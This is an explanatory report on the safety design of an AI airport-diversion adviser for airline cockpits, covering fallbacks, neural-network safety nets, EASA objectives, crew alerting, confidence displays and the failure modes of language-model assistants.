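On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, the readings became inconsistent, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilot flying pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, stalled, and hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

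The cockpit also had flight directors, pairs of bars on the main displays that show the pilot how to pitch and roll. The 2012 final report by France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, described how the bars disappeared and came back several times. They came back automatically whenever the computers again detected enough consistent airspeed readings, but in a different mode, which held the aircraft's vertical speed at that moment. The aircraft was climbing, so following the bars meant keeping the nose up when the crew needed to lower it.

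The BEA could not establish whether the pilot followed the flight director bars, though it considered this possible. The procedure for unreliable airspeed required the crew to switch the flight directors off, but they did not.

The BEA recommended that EASA require a review of the logic that brings the flight director bars back after they disappear, including when the crew should have to act to restore them. It also recommended a review of the display logic so that the bars either disappear or give suitable commands when the stall warning sounds.

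The stall warning had a related flaw. When measured airspeed fell below 60 knots, the computers discarded the angle-of-attack readings as invalid. Discarding doubtful data is usually sensible, but here it stopped the warning while the aircraft was deeply stalled. When the pilot lowered the nose, the measured speed rose and the warning started again, so the correct action appeared to bring the problem back. The BEA also asked for a review of this warning logic.

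These findings are the reason for the "recovering" mode. After an interruption, the adviser calculates a new ranking from current data, keeps it hidden during the checks, and then shows that a ranking is available. The pilot has to tap once to see it, so a new recommendation can't appear unnoticed where the old one had been.

### What can take over?

If the trained model fails, the simplest automatic fallback is a conventional algorithm, which could remove airports that fail the runway, fuel or weather limits and sort the rest by distance. In the brake-fault example it would give the same result as the model, with Airport A removed and B above C. An engineer can check every step of the algorithm. The list's heading has to state the sorting rule so that crews don't mistake the order for a recommendation. A fallback that uses the same incomplete fault list as the model will repeat the model's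 mistake.

A second option is a table that experts have checked in advance. An airline could list suitable diversion airports for each stretch of a route and each major type of fault. The table can't include the weather at the time of the flight, so the crew or the software would still have to check current conditions.

As a last resort, the crew follow a manual procedure that does not need the adviser but takes time and practice. Under EASA's objective HF-32, the system should propose a way round its own failure, such as a backup or a manual process. Under HF-33, it should also help carry out the solution, and the suggested method is for the system to act once the user confirms. The adviser should do this only to restart its own software, because entering a route would take it beyond Level 1B.

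Some fallbacks preserve the whole function. Newer versions of TCAS reduce radio traffic by using the positions that distant aircraft broadcast. If the aircraft loses its own satellite position, TCAS returns to interrogating the other aircraft's transponders. The crew still get both kinds of advisory, which is the best outcome when a second source of data exists.

### Safety nets for neural networks

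A safety net here is a neural network combined with a stored list of the cases the network gets wrong. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes two that Christensen, Stefani and colleagues built at DLR for simplified collision-avoidance systems. One system advises on turns and the other on climbs and descents.

The next generation of collision avoidance, ACAS X, uses enormous tables that give a score to each possible advisory in each situation. Even a much-reduced version of one table needs at least 4 gibibytes (GiB) of memory, while a recent flight management computer has about half a gigabyte. A neural network can store an approximation in far less space, but some of its answers will be wrong. The method deals with them in four steps:

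1. Train the network on every point in the table.
2. Run it on every point again and compare its choice with the table's.
3. Store each point where the two differ, with the correct advisory.
4. In flight, look in the stored list first, and use the network only if the case isn't there.

The network is deliberately tested on its training data. This would normally be a serious error, but here the table contains every case the system will ever use, and the network only has to reproduce the table.

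The horizontal system has 40 small networks with 53,792 points each, and the vertical system has 9 with about 4 million each. Christensen and colleagues tried 120 combinations of network size, depth and other settings, training each five times. Networks with three to five hidden layers of 50 to 100 nodes generally worked best.

| | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
| Points the networks got right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
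| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored exceptions | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Average time per answer (desktop processor) | 20 microseconds | 46 microseconds |

The vertical networks were wrong at roughly 800,000 points, so the list of exceptions takes up over 99% of that system's memory. A poor network makes the list longer but doesn't make the combined answers less accurate. The speed on a desktop processor is ample for a system that updates once a second, but most avionics are much slower.

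The combined system agrees with the table at every grid point, which Christensen and colleagues present as a way to meet several EASA verification objectives. For other uses, it matters that this guarantee holds only at those points. The grid has 41 values for the other aircraft's bearing, for example, spaced 9 degrees apart on average. The software moves each real situation to the nearest grid point, whereas the original tables interpolate between points. An earlier safety net used formal verification to cover the regions between points, but only for a restricted set of conditions. The guarantee also does not cover whether the table itself is right.

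The memory saving is less impressive than it looks, because the paper compares its results with the 4 GiB figure, which belongs to a much larger table. The horizontal system here fixes both aircraft at 200 feet per second, about 118 knots. On these small grids, a plain array with one byte per point for the best advisory would take about 2 MiB for the horizontal system and 35 MiB for the vertical one, less than the safety nets that were meant to save space. Christensen and colleagues estimate that more compact storage would cut the vertical system to about 20 MiB. They also state that a full-scale version would be considerably larger than theirs, so it is not yet known whether the method would save memory at that scale.

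The method is of little use for the diversion adviser's ranking model. If the model compares ten airports on five figures each, and each figure can take ten values, there are 10⁵⁰ possible cases and no table of correct answers to check them against. Landing distance is more manageable, since thirty weights, ten winds, ten temperatures, ten airport elevations, four runway conditions and 25 faults give 3 million combinations (again illustrative). But at two bytes each, the distances for all of them fit in 6 megabytes, so the developer could store the checked table and leave out the network. The table should round towards safety. An aircraft weighing 61 tonnes should get the distance for 62 tonnes, even if 60.5 is the nearest entry.

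### EASA's extra layer and the off switch

Developers may not be able to explain or verify a trained model as fully as EASA would like. Under Objective SRM-01, they decide, after planning all the other work, whether the evidence from learning assurance and explainability is sufficient or the remaining risk requires another layer of protection. They are more likely to need this layer at higher AI levels and for more critical functions. They also consider any in-service experience.

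SRM-02 then requires the developer to provide that layer. EASA suggests monitoring the model's output, cutting it off when necessary and recovering through a traditional backup. The backup has to go through the safety assessment, and may have to be independent of the model. The extra layer can't compensate for gaps in the safety assessment itself or in cybersecurity. (These objective numbers come from Issue 02. Proposed Issue 03 uses a new numbering scheme.)

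The other suggestion under SRM-02 is to let the user switch off the AI function, where relevant, to avoid being distracted by wrong outputs. A switch is easy to provide and useful, since a crew whose adviser keeps recommending a closed airport should be able to turn it off. But it helps only after someone has noticed the problem, so it doesn't protect against a plausible recommendation of Airport A. Crews under stress may also not use it. The Air France crew didn't turn off their flight directors, although they were able to and the procedure required it.

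The switch should remove the ranking from both pilots' screens, because otherwise one pilot might plan around advice that the other has rejected. It should leave the runway, weather and fuel pages unchanged. Preflight checks should include the switch's position, so that a new crew don't discover in an emergency that someone turned the adviser off the day before.

### When the voice interface fails

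Some advisers might take spoken questions, such as "Which airports have more than 2,500 metres of runway?" Engine noise, stress or a cold can make speech recognition unreliable while the rest of the system still works. Objective HF-21 requires a way to turn off spoken natural language and use another channel instead. HF-22 requires the system to assess how well the dialogue is going, and HF-23 requires it to be able to switch between free speech and a fixed set of standard phrases.

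According to EASA, when a voice interface is failing, the system has to offer another means of interaction, confirm that the alternative is working, and allow a return to speech when conditions improve. EASA states explicitly that muting the voice interface is neither sufficient nor acceptable. If the adviser detects the problem, it should announce that it intends to suspend speech and say what to use instead. Otherwise, a crew who asked about runways and heard nothing would not know whether the adviser had missed the question or found no suitable airport.

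The guidance on standard phrases seems inconsistent. The text for HF-23 recommends changing to them when performance drops, but according to the text for HF-21 they are no alternative when noise or strained speech is the cause. Both can be right if the response depends on the cause. Standard phrases help when the software recognises the words but misinterprets them, but when it can't recognise the words, the adviser should move to the screen and keypad. A practical trigger would be two failed attempts at the same request, since crews will mostly experience the problem as repeated attempts.

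### Partial advice or a clean withdrawal?

The case for partial advice is that most of the adviser's output may still be correct. If one airport's weather report is late, removing every runway length and fuel figure would make a busy crew look them up again for no safety benefit. TCAS and terrain warning systems both keep their working functions running when another part fails.

But partial advice can look complete. Suppose the weather for Airport C is missing, and the adviser ranks B first among the airports it could assess and lists C at the bottom as "not assessed". A hurried crew may conclude that B is better than C, even though the adviser has not compared them. The Hanover experiment suggests that a small label does little to prevent this mistake.

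Each partial mode also adds training and testing. If five inputs can each be present or missing, there are 32 combinations. The developer would have to test them all, and nobody will train pilots to recognise 32 versions of a page. This is a strong reason to group the combinations into two or three modes, even if the adviser sometimes withdraws more than it has to.

What the adviser keeps showing should depend on what the missing information could have revealed. It can keep showing a runway's length without the weather, because the length is correct either way. It should remove the ranking if any criterion is missing, because the ranking compares airports on all the criteria together. If fault messages are lost, even the "usable" labels are unsafe, and the adviser should withdraw completely. A developer could soften this rule by letting a pilot enter the faults by hand. The adviser could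 then check runways against those faults, but the crew would be responsible for making sure the list was complete.

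## How should it tell the crew that it is uncertain or has failed?

A degraded mode protects a crew only if they know the adviser is in it. If the ranking disappears, pilots could think that the adviser is still calculating, that no airport is usable, or that the software has crashed. The adviser needs a different message for each situation, and cockpit alerting rules determine how prominent each message may be.

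### Four messages

The adviser must tell the crew when its ranking is uncertain, when the situation is outside its limits, when an input is missing, and when it has failed. All wording and figures given for the adviser are illustrative.

| Message | Example wording | When it appears | What the crew should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | "B and C close. Wind at B changing" | With the ranking | Compare the two airports and choose on other grounds |
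| Outside limits | "NO RANKING. Not tested for these two faults together" | When the crew ask for a ranking, or at once if one is on the screen | Choose from the facts without waiting |
| Input missing | "NO RANKING. C weather 85 min old. Next report due 14:50" | When a report the ranking needs becomes too old | Ask for the weather by radio, or wait if fuel allows |
| Failed | "ADVISER FAILED. Use diversion checklist" | At once | Stop using the page and follow the manual procedure |

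A ranking is uncertain when it has passed every monitor but the order could easily have been different. The leading airports are all usable and their scores are close, so the crew lose little by picking any of them. The model could still produce a ranking outside its limits, and that ranking might be right, but nobody has evidence that it is.

The crew would not know whether waiting is worthwhile if the system showed only a single message such as "advice unavailable", although that would be simpler. An aircraft that uses 2.4 tonnes of fuel an hour burns 400 kilograms during a ten-minute wait.

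The wording should depend on what the crew have to do, even when the technical cause suggests another message. For example, losing the aircraft's fault messages is technically a missing input, but it makes every landing distance unreliable, so the crew should see "ADVISER FAILED. Aircraft faults not received".

Short messages are also easy to misread. Under EASA's guidance on alerting, designers should look for misinterpretations that could increase the danger, such as a crew taking a fire warning for one engine to mean a fire in another. A hurried pilot could similarly take "NO WEATHER AT C" to mean that the weather at C is fine.

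### Warning, caution and advisory alerts

CS 25.1322, EASA's rule on crew alerting in large aeroplanes, sorts alerts into three classes by how urgently the crew must notice and respond.

| Class | Crew awareness | Crew response | Colour | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Immediate | Immediate | Red | At least two senses, such as a light and a sound |
| Caution | Immediate | Later | Amber or yellow | At least two senses |
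| Advisory | Needed, but not immediately | Possibly later | Any except red or green | Normally visual only |

Green is unsuitable for an advisory alert because it usually means that a condition is normal. The term "advisory alert" is unrelated to advisory AI, and aviation uses the word "advisory" inconsistently. For example, a "resolution advisory" from a collision-avoidance system requires an immediate response, and EASA's guidance classifies it as a time-critical warning.

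None of the adviser's four messages needs to be a warning. The uncertainty message should appear beside the ranking without triggering an alert, because alerts are for abnormal conditions and it is normal for two airports to have similar scores. A missing input or a situation outside the limits should trigger an advisory alert during a diversion, when the crew are likely to be looking at the page. In ordinary cruise, the page can show the age of each weather report.

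If the adviser fails in the cruise, the crew should get an advisory alert, since they may want to plan differently without it. The alert should be a caution if the crew are using a ranking from the adviser at the time. EASA's guidance allows an alert to move to a more urgent class in some phases of flight.

A caution is most clearly justified when the adviser has to withdraw its advice. Suppose the brake-fault message reaches it eight minutes late, after the crew have turned towards Airport A. The adviser now has the right landing distance, but the crew have closed its page and are flying to a runway that is too short. They need a sound and an amber message reading "AIRPORT A: RUNWAY TOO SHORT".

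This conflicts with the earlier rule that the adviser makes no sounds on final approach. EASA supports holding back alerts that could dangerously distract a crew, but expects the developer to show that the delay does not harm safety. That would be hard to show here, because a crew on final approach can often still abandon the landing. This caution should therefore be an exception.

Where possible, new alerts should go through the aircraft's existing alerting system, which puts the most urgent first. An adviser on a tablet may have no connection to that system, and a rule about aircraft design does not directly cover portable devices. The adviser should still use the same colours as the aircraft's alerts, because pilots will read them the same way on a tablet.

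CS 25.1322 also limits the use of red, amber and yellow outside alerts. A developer who wants to use these colours elsewhere must show an operational need, as with weather radar displays. Marking every slightly wet runway in red, as the system in the Hanover experiment did, would be hard to justify on a certified display.

### Silencing an alert

Crews can deal with an alert in several ways, and the differences matter when the alert is faulty. Acknowledging it stops the light and sound for that occurrence. Clearing it removes the message from the list, but the crew should be able to recall the message while the condition lasts. An inhibit prevents an alert from appearing, for example during take-off.

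CS 25.1322 also requires a way to suppress an alert's light or sound if the alerting function has failed and is interfering with the crew's ability to fly safely. The control must not be somewhere that a pilot could operate it by accident or habit. A clear annunciation must show that the alert is suppressed. Pulling a circuit breaker is not acceptable as the main method.

Suppose a faulty connector in the alerting circuit sets off the adviser's failure caution every minute. One pilot suppresses the sound, and the page shows "ADVISER ALERTS SUPPRESSED" until the sound is restored. Without that line, the other pilot could take the silence to mean that the adviser was working normally.

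### Why a silent failure is unacceptable

If the adviser stops without a message and an old ranking stays on the screen, the failure changes from loss of advice to misleading advice. In the illustrative classes used earlier, that can raise the failure condition from minor to hazardous.

EASA asks developers to assess the failure of a function together with the failure of its alert, including any single fault that could cause both. Suppose the adviser fails once in 10,000 flight hours and its failure alert is unavailable 1 time in 1,000. If the two are independent, the adviser fails without an alert at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, which just meets the limit for a hazardous condition. If 1% of the adviser's failures also disable the alert, the rate is about 10⁻⁶ per hour, ten times the limit.

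Software that writes its own failure message has this weakness, since a crash stops both the message and the ranking. The timer described earlier, which runs outside the adviser's computer and deletes old rankings, should therefore also display the failure message. When the adviser is working, it should display a sign of this, such as the time of its last calculation, so that pilots don't have to infer it from the lack of an alert.

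A monitor can also fail silently, as the hazard assessment showed. The adviser should treat a monitor failure as its own failure and withdraw the ranking.

### Does it help to show confidence?

An alert shows that something has changed, while a confidence display continuously shows the crew how far to rely on the advice. The best evidence for using one in a cockpit comes from McGuirl and Sarter (2006), who tested a neural-network decision aid that helped pilots detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Two groups of 15 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a motion-base simulator. One group knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other also saw its confidence, updated continually.

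The pilots who received updates on the aid's confidence had significantly fewer icing-related stalls. They were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely.

Updated confidence could help a crew choose which recommendations to check. Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations and 20 are wrong. It gives high confidence to 60, of which 3 are wrong, and low confidence to 40, of which 17 are wrong. A crew with time to check 40 recommendations would find about 8 errors by choosing at random, but could find 17 by checking those with low confidence.

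The benefit could be smaller for diversions than for icing. A pilot can soon tell from how the aircraft flies whether the response to icing is working, but a crew flying to Airport B may get no such evidence until they are close to it. The pilots in the icing study also had 28 approaches in which to learn how the aid behaved. At one diversion per 10,000 flight hours, a pilot who flies 700 hours a year would divert about once in 14 years, so nearly all the practice would have to come from simulators. The evidence from other tasks is also mixed. Showing the system's confidence did not help in the experiment with uninhabited vehicles described earlier.

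In *Building Trust by Supporting Situation Awareness*, Storath, Zhang and colleagues (2022) showed professional pilots two clickable mock-ups of a diversion assistant, using the case of a passenger with a heart attack. The first mock-up displayed airport data and marked values that needed attention. The second ranked airports by criteria the pilot had set, and used colour to show the degree of certainty that each airport met them. The pilots refused to work out during an emergency how far to trust the system, and wanted its trustworthiness guaranteed beforehand. They seemed to prefer the first mock-up's unobtrusive hints to the second's ranking.

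This doesn't contradict the icing result, because the icing study measured how pilots flew, while Storath and colleagues collected pilots' reactions to a mock-up. They describe their study as work in progress and its findings as preliminary. Pilots might dislike a confidence display and still make better decisions with it, or the reverse.

How much people say they trust a system can also differ from how much they rely on it. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviews six studies from outside aviation. In the only one that deliberately introduced AI errors to test how people adjusted, participants' stated trust fell more after the errors than their reliance on the system did. In another, higher risk affected stated trust more than reliance. Six studies are too few to establish a general rule, but they are a good reason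 to record which airport a pilot chooses as well as ask whether the pilot trusts the display.

The pilots' objection is reasonable, and the designer can address much of it. No developer can guarantee that a trained model is always right, but the software can withhold any ranking that falls below a tested threshold, which relieves the crew of part of the decision about whether to trust it. The crew then have to judge only whether the top option's lead is clear or narrow. More detailed confidence information can remain available in the cruise, when they have time to use it.

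### Numbers, bands, words and trends

Fike and colleagues say that calibrated confidence displays still need systematic comparison under realistic stress, so the comparison here rests mainly on reasoning about the task.

| Format | Example | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | "B best: 83%" | Shows small differences, and the developer can check it against past cases | Looks more exact than it may be, and takes thought to interpret |
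| Band | Two of three bars filled | Quick to read, and each band can have its own procedure | A tiny change can move the advice into another band |
| Words | "B probably best" | Needs no legend | Two pilots may understand "probably" differently |
| Trend | "B's lead: shrinking for 10 min" | Gives notice before the order changes | Takes up space and attention, and needs some history |

Whatever the format, the display has to make clear what the confidence refers to. "83%" could mean the chance that airport B is usable, that it is the best airport, or that the aircraft will land there with enough fuel. A 40% chance of being the best of ten airports could put B well ahead of the others, but a 40% chance of being usable would be alarming.

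The second mock-up from Storath and colleagues coloured its cells from green through white to red. The colours were meant to show how certain the system was that an airport met a criterion, but the shade depended on how far the value was from the limit. If the crosswind limit was 15 knots and the last report gave 3, the cell would be deep green because the margin was large, even if the report was an hour old and an approaching storm made the current crosswind uncertain. The adviser should show the 3 knots and the age of the report separately.

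Two confidence bands with fixed labels, "clear lead" and "close", seem the best choice for the adviser. If confidence is too low for either band, the adviser gives no ranking. The labels avoid vague words like "probably", and the developer can test each band by counting how often experts agreed with the top-ranked airport. A change of band should require a clear difference in confidence, for the same reason that a change of mode does. The exact confidence value can go in the recorded data.

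Showing a trend is probably more useful for the underlying facts than for the confidence. "Wind at B: 12, 16, 21 knots" shows the crew why B's lead is shrinking and gives them figures they can check by radio. With a falling confidence line, they would know only that something was getting worse.

### Nuisance alerts

A false alert comes from a fault in the alerting system, such as a broken sensor. A nuisance alert is one the crew don't need at that moment, though the system is working as designed. CS 25.1322 requires designers to minimise the effects of both. According to EASA's guidance, these alerts add work, distract the crew and reduce confidence in the system, so pilots may ignore a real alert later.

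An adviser could easily produce many nuisance alerts. Suppose it monitors 20 airports along a route, and the weather report for each becomes too old about once every 20 hours. If it alerted the crew each time, they would get about one alert an hour, or eight in an eight-hour flight, mostly about airports they will never use. Even a perfectly accurate model would produce these alerts. The adviser should alert the crew about old weather reports only during a diversion, and only for airports that could affect their choice.

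One fault can also set off many alerts at once. If the weather datalink stops, all 20 reports go out of date at about the same time. EASA's guidance allows the system to combine the resulting alerts into a single higher-level one, so the crew would see "WEATHER NOT RECEIVED SINCE 13:40" once.

With fewer alerts, a crew who saw no message in the cruise might not learn that the adviser lacks weather data until they need it. Showing the status of each data source in a line on the page, and checking that page before flights over remote areas, would reduce this risk without adding an alert.

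### How much diagnosis can a busy crew use?

Six objectives in EASA's Issue 02 cover what the user should know about the limits and failures of an AI-based system.

| Objective | What EASA asks for | In the diversion adviser |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-18 | Training and instructions for handling the results of the input and confidence monitors | A short procedure for each message |
| EXP-19 | Information about unsafe operating conditions, in time for the user to act | A message before the crew commit to an airport |
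| HF-31 | A diagnosis of the failure and the relevant information about it | The effect first, the cause on request |
| HF-32 | A proposed solution | The name of the manual procedure, or the time of the next weather report |
| HF-33 | Help with carrying out the solution | A restart of the adviser's own software once a pilot confirms |
| HF-34 | Information that the system keeps logs of failures for later analysis | A line in the manual and on the maintenance page |

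Some of these objectives may not apply to a Level 1B system. In the introduction to its human-factors guidance, EASA provides a set of design principles for explainability at Level 1B and says that it developed new objectives for Level 2. EXP-18 and EXP-19 are in the part on explainability, so they probably apply to the adviser. HF-31 to HF-34 are in the part on failure management and may be meant only for Level 2. A developer should confirm this against the colour-coded tables in Chapter D, which assign levels to each objective.

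Even if the four HF objectives turn out not to apply, a developer still has to address their subject. CS 25.1322 already requires that alerts help the crew identify the condition and decide what to do, which covers much of HF-31 and some of HF-32. EASA also considers its existing rule on cockpit design and human error, CS 25.1302, a valid starting point for Level 1 systems.

EXP-18 should be taken literally. The manual should explain what to do about every message a monitor can produce, and the crew should have practised doing it. EASA's alerting guidance adds that an alert should lead the crew to the correct procedure, and that certification tests should verify that it does. The Hanover experiment suggested that a general briefing about the system's limits is unlikely to be enough. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA made the broader point that placing a human "in the loop"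 is not enough unless the role is workable.

HF-31 is harder to apply in a cockpit. The suggested way to meet it is to tell users what went wrong, why it happened and how it affects the results. A pilot who reads 200 words a minute needs 18 seconds to read a 60-word diagnosis, but about 2 seconds for an eight-word message. EASA warns under EXP-13 that a long explanation is of little use in a critical situation if the user can't absorb it.

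A practical rule is to tell the crew the cause only if it would change what they do next. "C weather not received" is worth showing because they can ask for the weather by radio. "Memory error in scoring module" belongs in the maintenance log, because the crew respond to any software crash by using the checklist. Knowing that the log exists may save a pilot from trying to write down what happened. That is perhaps the best argument for HF-34, but the crew can learn about the log in training.

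Parts of the guidance on HF-32 would suit an office system better than a cockpit. It suggests giving users a repair timeline with updates and a way to get support. The time of the next weather report is useful because a crew can compare the wait with their remaining fuel, but a repair estimate for crashed software would usually be a guess, and the crew might delay a decision because of it.

A diagnosis can also be wrong. If no weather has arrived for 40 minutes, the datalink may have failed, the ground station may have stopped sending, or the adviser's own receiver may be faulty. The message "DATALINK FAILED" could lead a crew to stop using a link that still works for messages to their airline. "WEATHER NOT RECEIVED SINCE 13:40" reports only what the software has detected, and the crew can still check the link.

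## What further requirements does a language model bring?

The adviser described so far picks its messages from a list the developer wrote in advance. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, composes its own sentences. A pilot could ask "Can we still reach C if we hold for ten minutes?" and get an answer that nobody had checked before the flight. The earlier requirements on data, monitors and alerts still apply, but they don't cover errors in the wording.

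A language model builds a reply piece by piece, each time choosing a likely continuation of the text so far. Training gives it a broad knowledge of aviation but not a dependable copy of any one manual, so developers usually add a search step, known as retrieval:

1. Software collects the aircraft's position, fuel, fault messages and other data.
2. It searches a library of manuals and checklists for the passages closest in meaning to the question or fault.
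3. It combines the data, the passages and the question into one long input.
4. The model writes a reply, which appears on a screen or goes to a speech synthesiser.

### What exists and what is only proposed

*LeRAAT* (Schlichting, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2025) describes a working prototype from Stanford University that runs in the X-Plane flight simulator with a simulated Airbus A320neo. A plug-in reads the aircraft's data and fault messages and sends them to a relay server when the pilot asks a question or a master warning or caution comes on. The server adds the runways and weather at nearby airports, retrieves the ten most relevant passages from the aircraft's documents, and passes everything to OpenAI's GPT-4o model. LeRAAT has three states. In "armed" it only monitors for warnings, in "active" it gives guidance on the situation, and in "interactive" the pilot can ask questions.

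Three professional pilots tried LeRAAT in two scenarios. In the first, the fuel in the two wings became unbalanced on a flight from Miami to San Francisco. LeRAAT identified a possible leak and listed diversion airports in order of priority. In the second, two hydraulic pumps failed on final approach to Seattle in poor weather, and it advised landing because more systems might fail if the flight continued. All three pilots valued the comparison of nearby airports. They wanted to speak instead of type, and asked for data on runway directions and official notices to pilots.

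Pilots who followed the advice finished sooner, but three pilots are too few to show that the tool saves time. Schlichting and colleagues do not report an error rate or response times. The Seattle scenario also raises a design problem, because the warning opened the tool automatically on final approach, whereas the Cranfield pilots wanted their assistant to wait until they were ready.

The same laboratory has tested an iPad-based assistant in a real aircraft. According to FlightGlobal's *US Air Force partners with Stanford University to test cockpit AI*, 24 student test pilots flew a Learjet 25 with and without the assistant, and researchers used a simulator for failures too dangerous to try in flight. The researchers were still analysing the results when the article appeared.

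*AviationLMM* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), written at China Southern Airlines, proposes a single model that would take in radio speech, flight data, video and documents. On the flight deck, it would act as a "virtual co-pilot" that speaks advice, lists procedure steps and shows short-term forecasts, with alerts in 100 to 500 milliseconds. The alert times are targets, as the paper contains no experiment. The general design generates its output in regional data centres, but the flight-deck version would use computers on the aircraft and a local gateway. A developer would have to decide how much runs on board, because advice that depends on a datalink would be lost if the link failed.

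Some of the commercial work in 2026 begins with less urgent jobs. Airbus signed an agreement with the French company Mistral AI in May, and their work will start with documentation and pilot assistance, according to Aviation Week's *Airbus' Link With Mistral AI Targets Documentation, Pilot Assistance*. Ryan (2026), in *Jeppesen ForeFlight Expands AI Into Airline Operations*, reports that the company's new AI agents will first handle crew scheduling and disruptions. Merlin Labs has gone beyond advisory AI with a system that can turn the aircraft. On a test flight described in CNN's *AI is learning to fly airplanes*, the system listened to a mock air traffic controller and made the turn once the test pilot had said "Authorize".

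### New failures and a requirement for each

All the settings in this table are illustrative.

| Failure | Example | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Invented step | The reply adds a step that is not in the checklist | Show checklist steps word for word, with the document, revision and page |
| Answer without a source | The search finds nothing and the model answers from memory | Show "NOT IN MANUALS" if no passage passes the relevance threshold |
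| Wrong aircraft version | The passage is correct for an aircraft with different brakes | Search only documents that apply to this aircraft's serial number and modifications |
| Omitted condition | "Open the cabin vents", without "once the fire is out" | Show every condition, warning and exception attached to a step |
| Changing answers | The reply favours B, then C, with the same data | Give the same ranking and checklist across 60 repeats and 10 wordings |
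| Hidden doubt | "B is your best option" when B and C are nearly equal | Use fixed wording for critical items, chosen by conventional software |
| Slow reply | The answer arrives after 40 seconds | Show a complete reply within 5 seconds, or "NO ANSWER. Use checklist" |

Retrieval makes invented content less common but doesn't stop it. *Evaluating the Performance of RAG Methods for Conversational AI* (2025) describes an airport assistant that invented content in about 10% of cases with ordinary retrieval, mainly flight destinations missing from its data. Turning questions into database queries reduced the problem without eliminating it.

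The word-for-word requirement is easy to test, because software can compare each displayed step with the manual. It is also easy to implement by having the model return only a passage number, which conventional software then uses to copy the text from the manual to the screen.

### Will it refuse when it should?

*A Retrieval-Augmented Language Assistant for Unmanned Aircraft Safety Assessment and Regulatory Compliance* (Immordino, Vaiuso and Righi, 2026) tests an assistant that answers questions about EASA's drone rules. Its instructions tell the model to use only the retrieved passages, cite them, and say when evidence is missing. The researchers asked each question in three ways.

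| Wording of the question | Right passage among the top 10 | Answers fully supported by the passages |
|---|---|---|
| The document's own terms | 100% | 50% |
| Synonyms | 100% | 25% |
| Completely reworded | 75% | 50% |

Finding the right passage was clearly not enough, although the test was very small. The paper describes five questions per wording, but its percentages fit four, so one answer moves a figure by 25 points. Half of the answers in the first row fall into none of the paper's categories (supported, unsupported or incomplete), so it is unclear what was wrong with them.

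Immordino and colleagues recommend that the assistant refuse or state its limits when evidence is weak, but they did not measure how often it did. When retrieval was poor, the assistant tended, despite its instructions, to give plausible answers that omitted conditions, exceptions or thresholds. *A Lightweight Multi-Expert Generative Language Model System* (2025) also notes that retrieval systems sometimes fail to refuse when the documents lack the answer.

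An instruction to the model is therefore a weak safeguard, and conventional software should enforce the refusal. If no passage scores above a tested threshold, the software shows "NOT IN MANUALS" without running the model. This works when the search finds nothing relevant, but not when it finds a similar passage that lacks the answer, so the test needs unanswerable questions of both kinds. It also needs answerable questions, because otherwise a system that refused everything would pass. For illustration, a developer might require at least 495 refusals on 500 unanswerable questions and at least 475 correct answers on 500 answerable ones.

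### Plausible advice for the wrong aircraft

*AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 language models on simulated emergencies in two light aircraft, the Cessna 172S and the twin-engine Piper PA-44. The models read instruments and set switches in 73 tasks, with three attempts at each. They had no emergency checklists to consult, so they relied on general knowledge. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, completed 72.6% of its attempts without breaking a safety rule. OpenAI has since released stronger models, so the types of error are probably more informative than the score.

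Some errors came from reasoning that sounded sensible but contradicted the aircraft's handbook. One model, restoring electrical power after a fire in the Cessna, left the standby battery off because the fire procedure had included switching it off. Similar reasoning recurred across models in four types of emergency. GPT-5.6-sol succeeded in 40% of its attempts at those tasks, compared with 80% on a comparison set that the weakest models had found equally hard. Across all 12 models, success rose much less with overall ability on those tasks than on others. A better model alone may therefore not solve this problem.

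An airline's aircraft can differ, for example in their brakes. The software should exclude documents for other versions of the aircraft before it searches, because a search based on meaning scores two passages almost the same when they differ by only one number. The developer can test this by adding passages for other versions that nearly match the correct ones to the library, and checking that the software never displays them.

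An answer can omit a condition even when it draws on the right document. The Cessna handbook allows the crew to open the cabin vents only "when sure that fire is completely extinguished", and a short summary could easily drop that condition. How the developer divides the manual also affects this risk. LeRAAT cuts documents into short, overlapping pieces, which could separate a step from a warning on the previous page. Immordino and colleagues divided the core rules by hand, with one piece for each article or guidance entry. This takes longer but seems better for checklists.

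### Different answers to the same question

One successful demonstration is weak evidence that a language model will perform a task reliably. In the tests by Yuan and colleagues, 31% of the combinations of model and task had both successes and failures over three attempts. GPT-5.6-sol succeeded all three times on 53% of tasks. That figure would have been 38% if every attempt had had the same independent 72.6% chance of success, so the model was more reliable on some tasks than on others. For 10 of the 12 models, more than half of the missed steps were ones the model had completed in another attempt at the same task.

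Some of the variation is deliberate, because the software normally picks at random among likely next words. A developer can turn this off, but a reworded question may still produce a different answer, so the test should vary the wording as well as repeat the question. If an answer changes 5% of the time, three repeats would reveal the change in only about 14% of tests, while 60 repeats would reveal it in about 95%.

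A repeatable answer can still be wrong. In a second test, the drone assistant gave the same rating of air risk in 97% of repeated runs, but its majority answer was right only about 80% of the time. A pilot who asks twice and gets the same answer could mistake the repetition for confirmation.

### Confident wording and slow replies

One model in the cockpit tests explained an active electrical-fire warning as probably left over from a fire that was already out. The explanation reads like an expert's, with nothing in its style to mark it as a guess. Asking the model how sure it is may not help much. Immordino and colleagues note from earlier research that models' stated confidence often has little relation to whether they are right.

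The adviser's labels "clear lead" and "close" should therefore come from the monitors described earlier, and the model should not be able to change them. Numbers should also come from outside the model. For example, a LeRAAT pilot could ask how long the fuel would last, and conventional software should calculate that figure and insert it directly into the reply.

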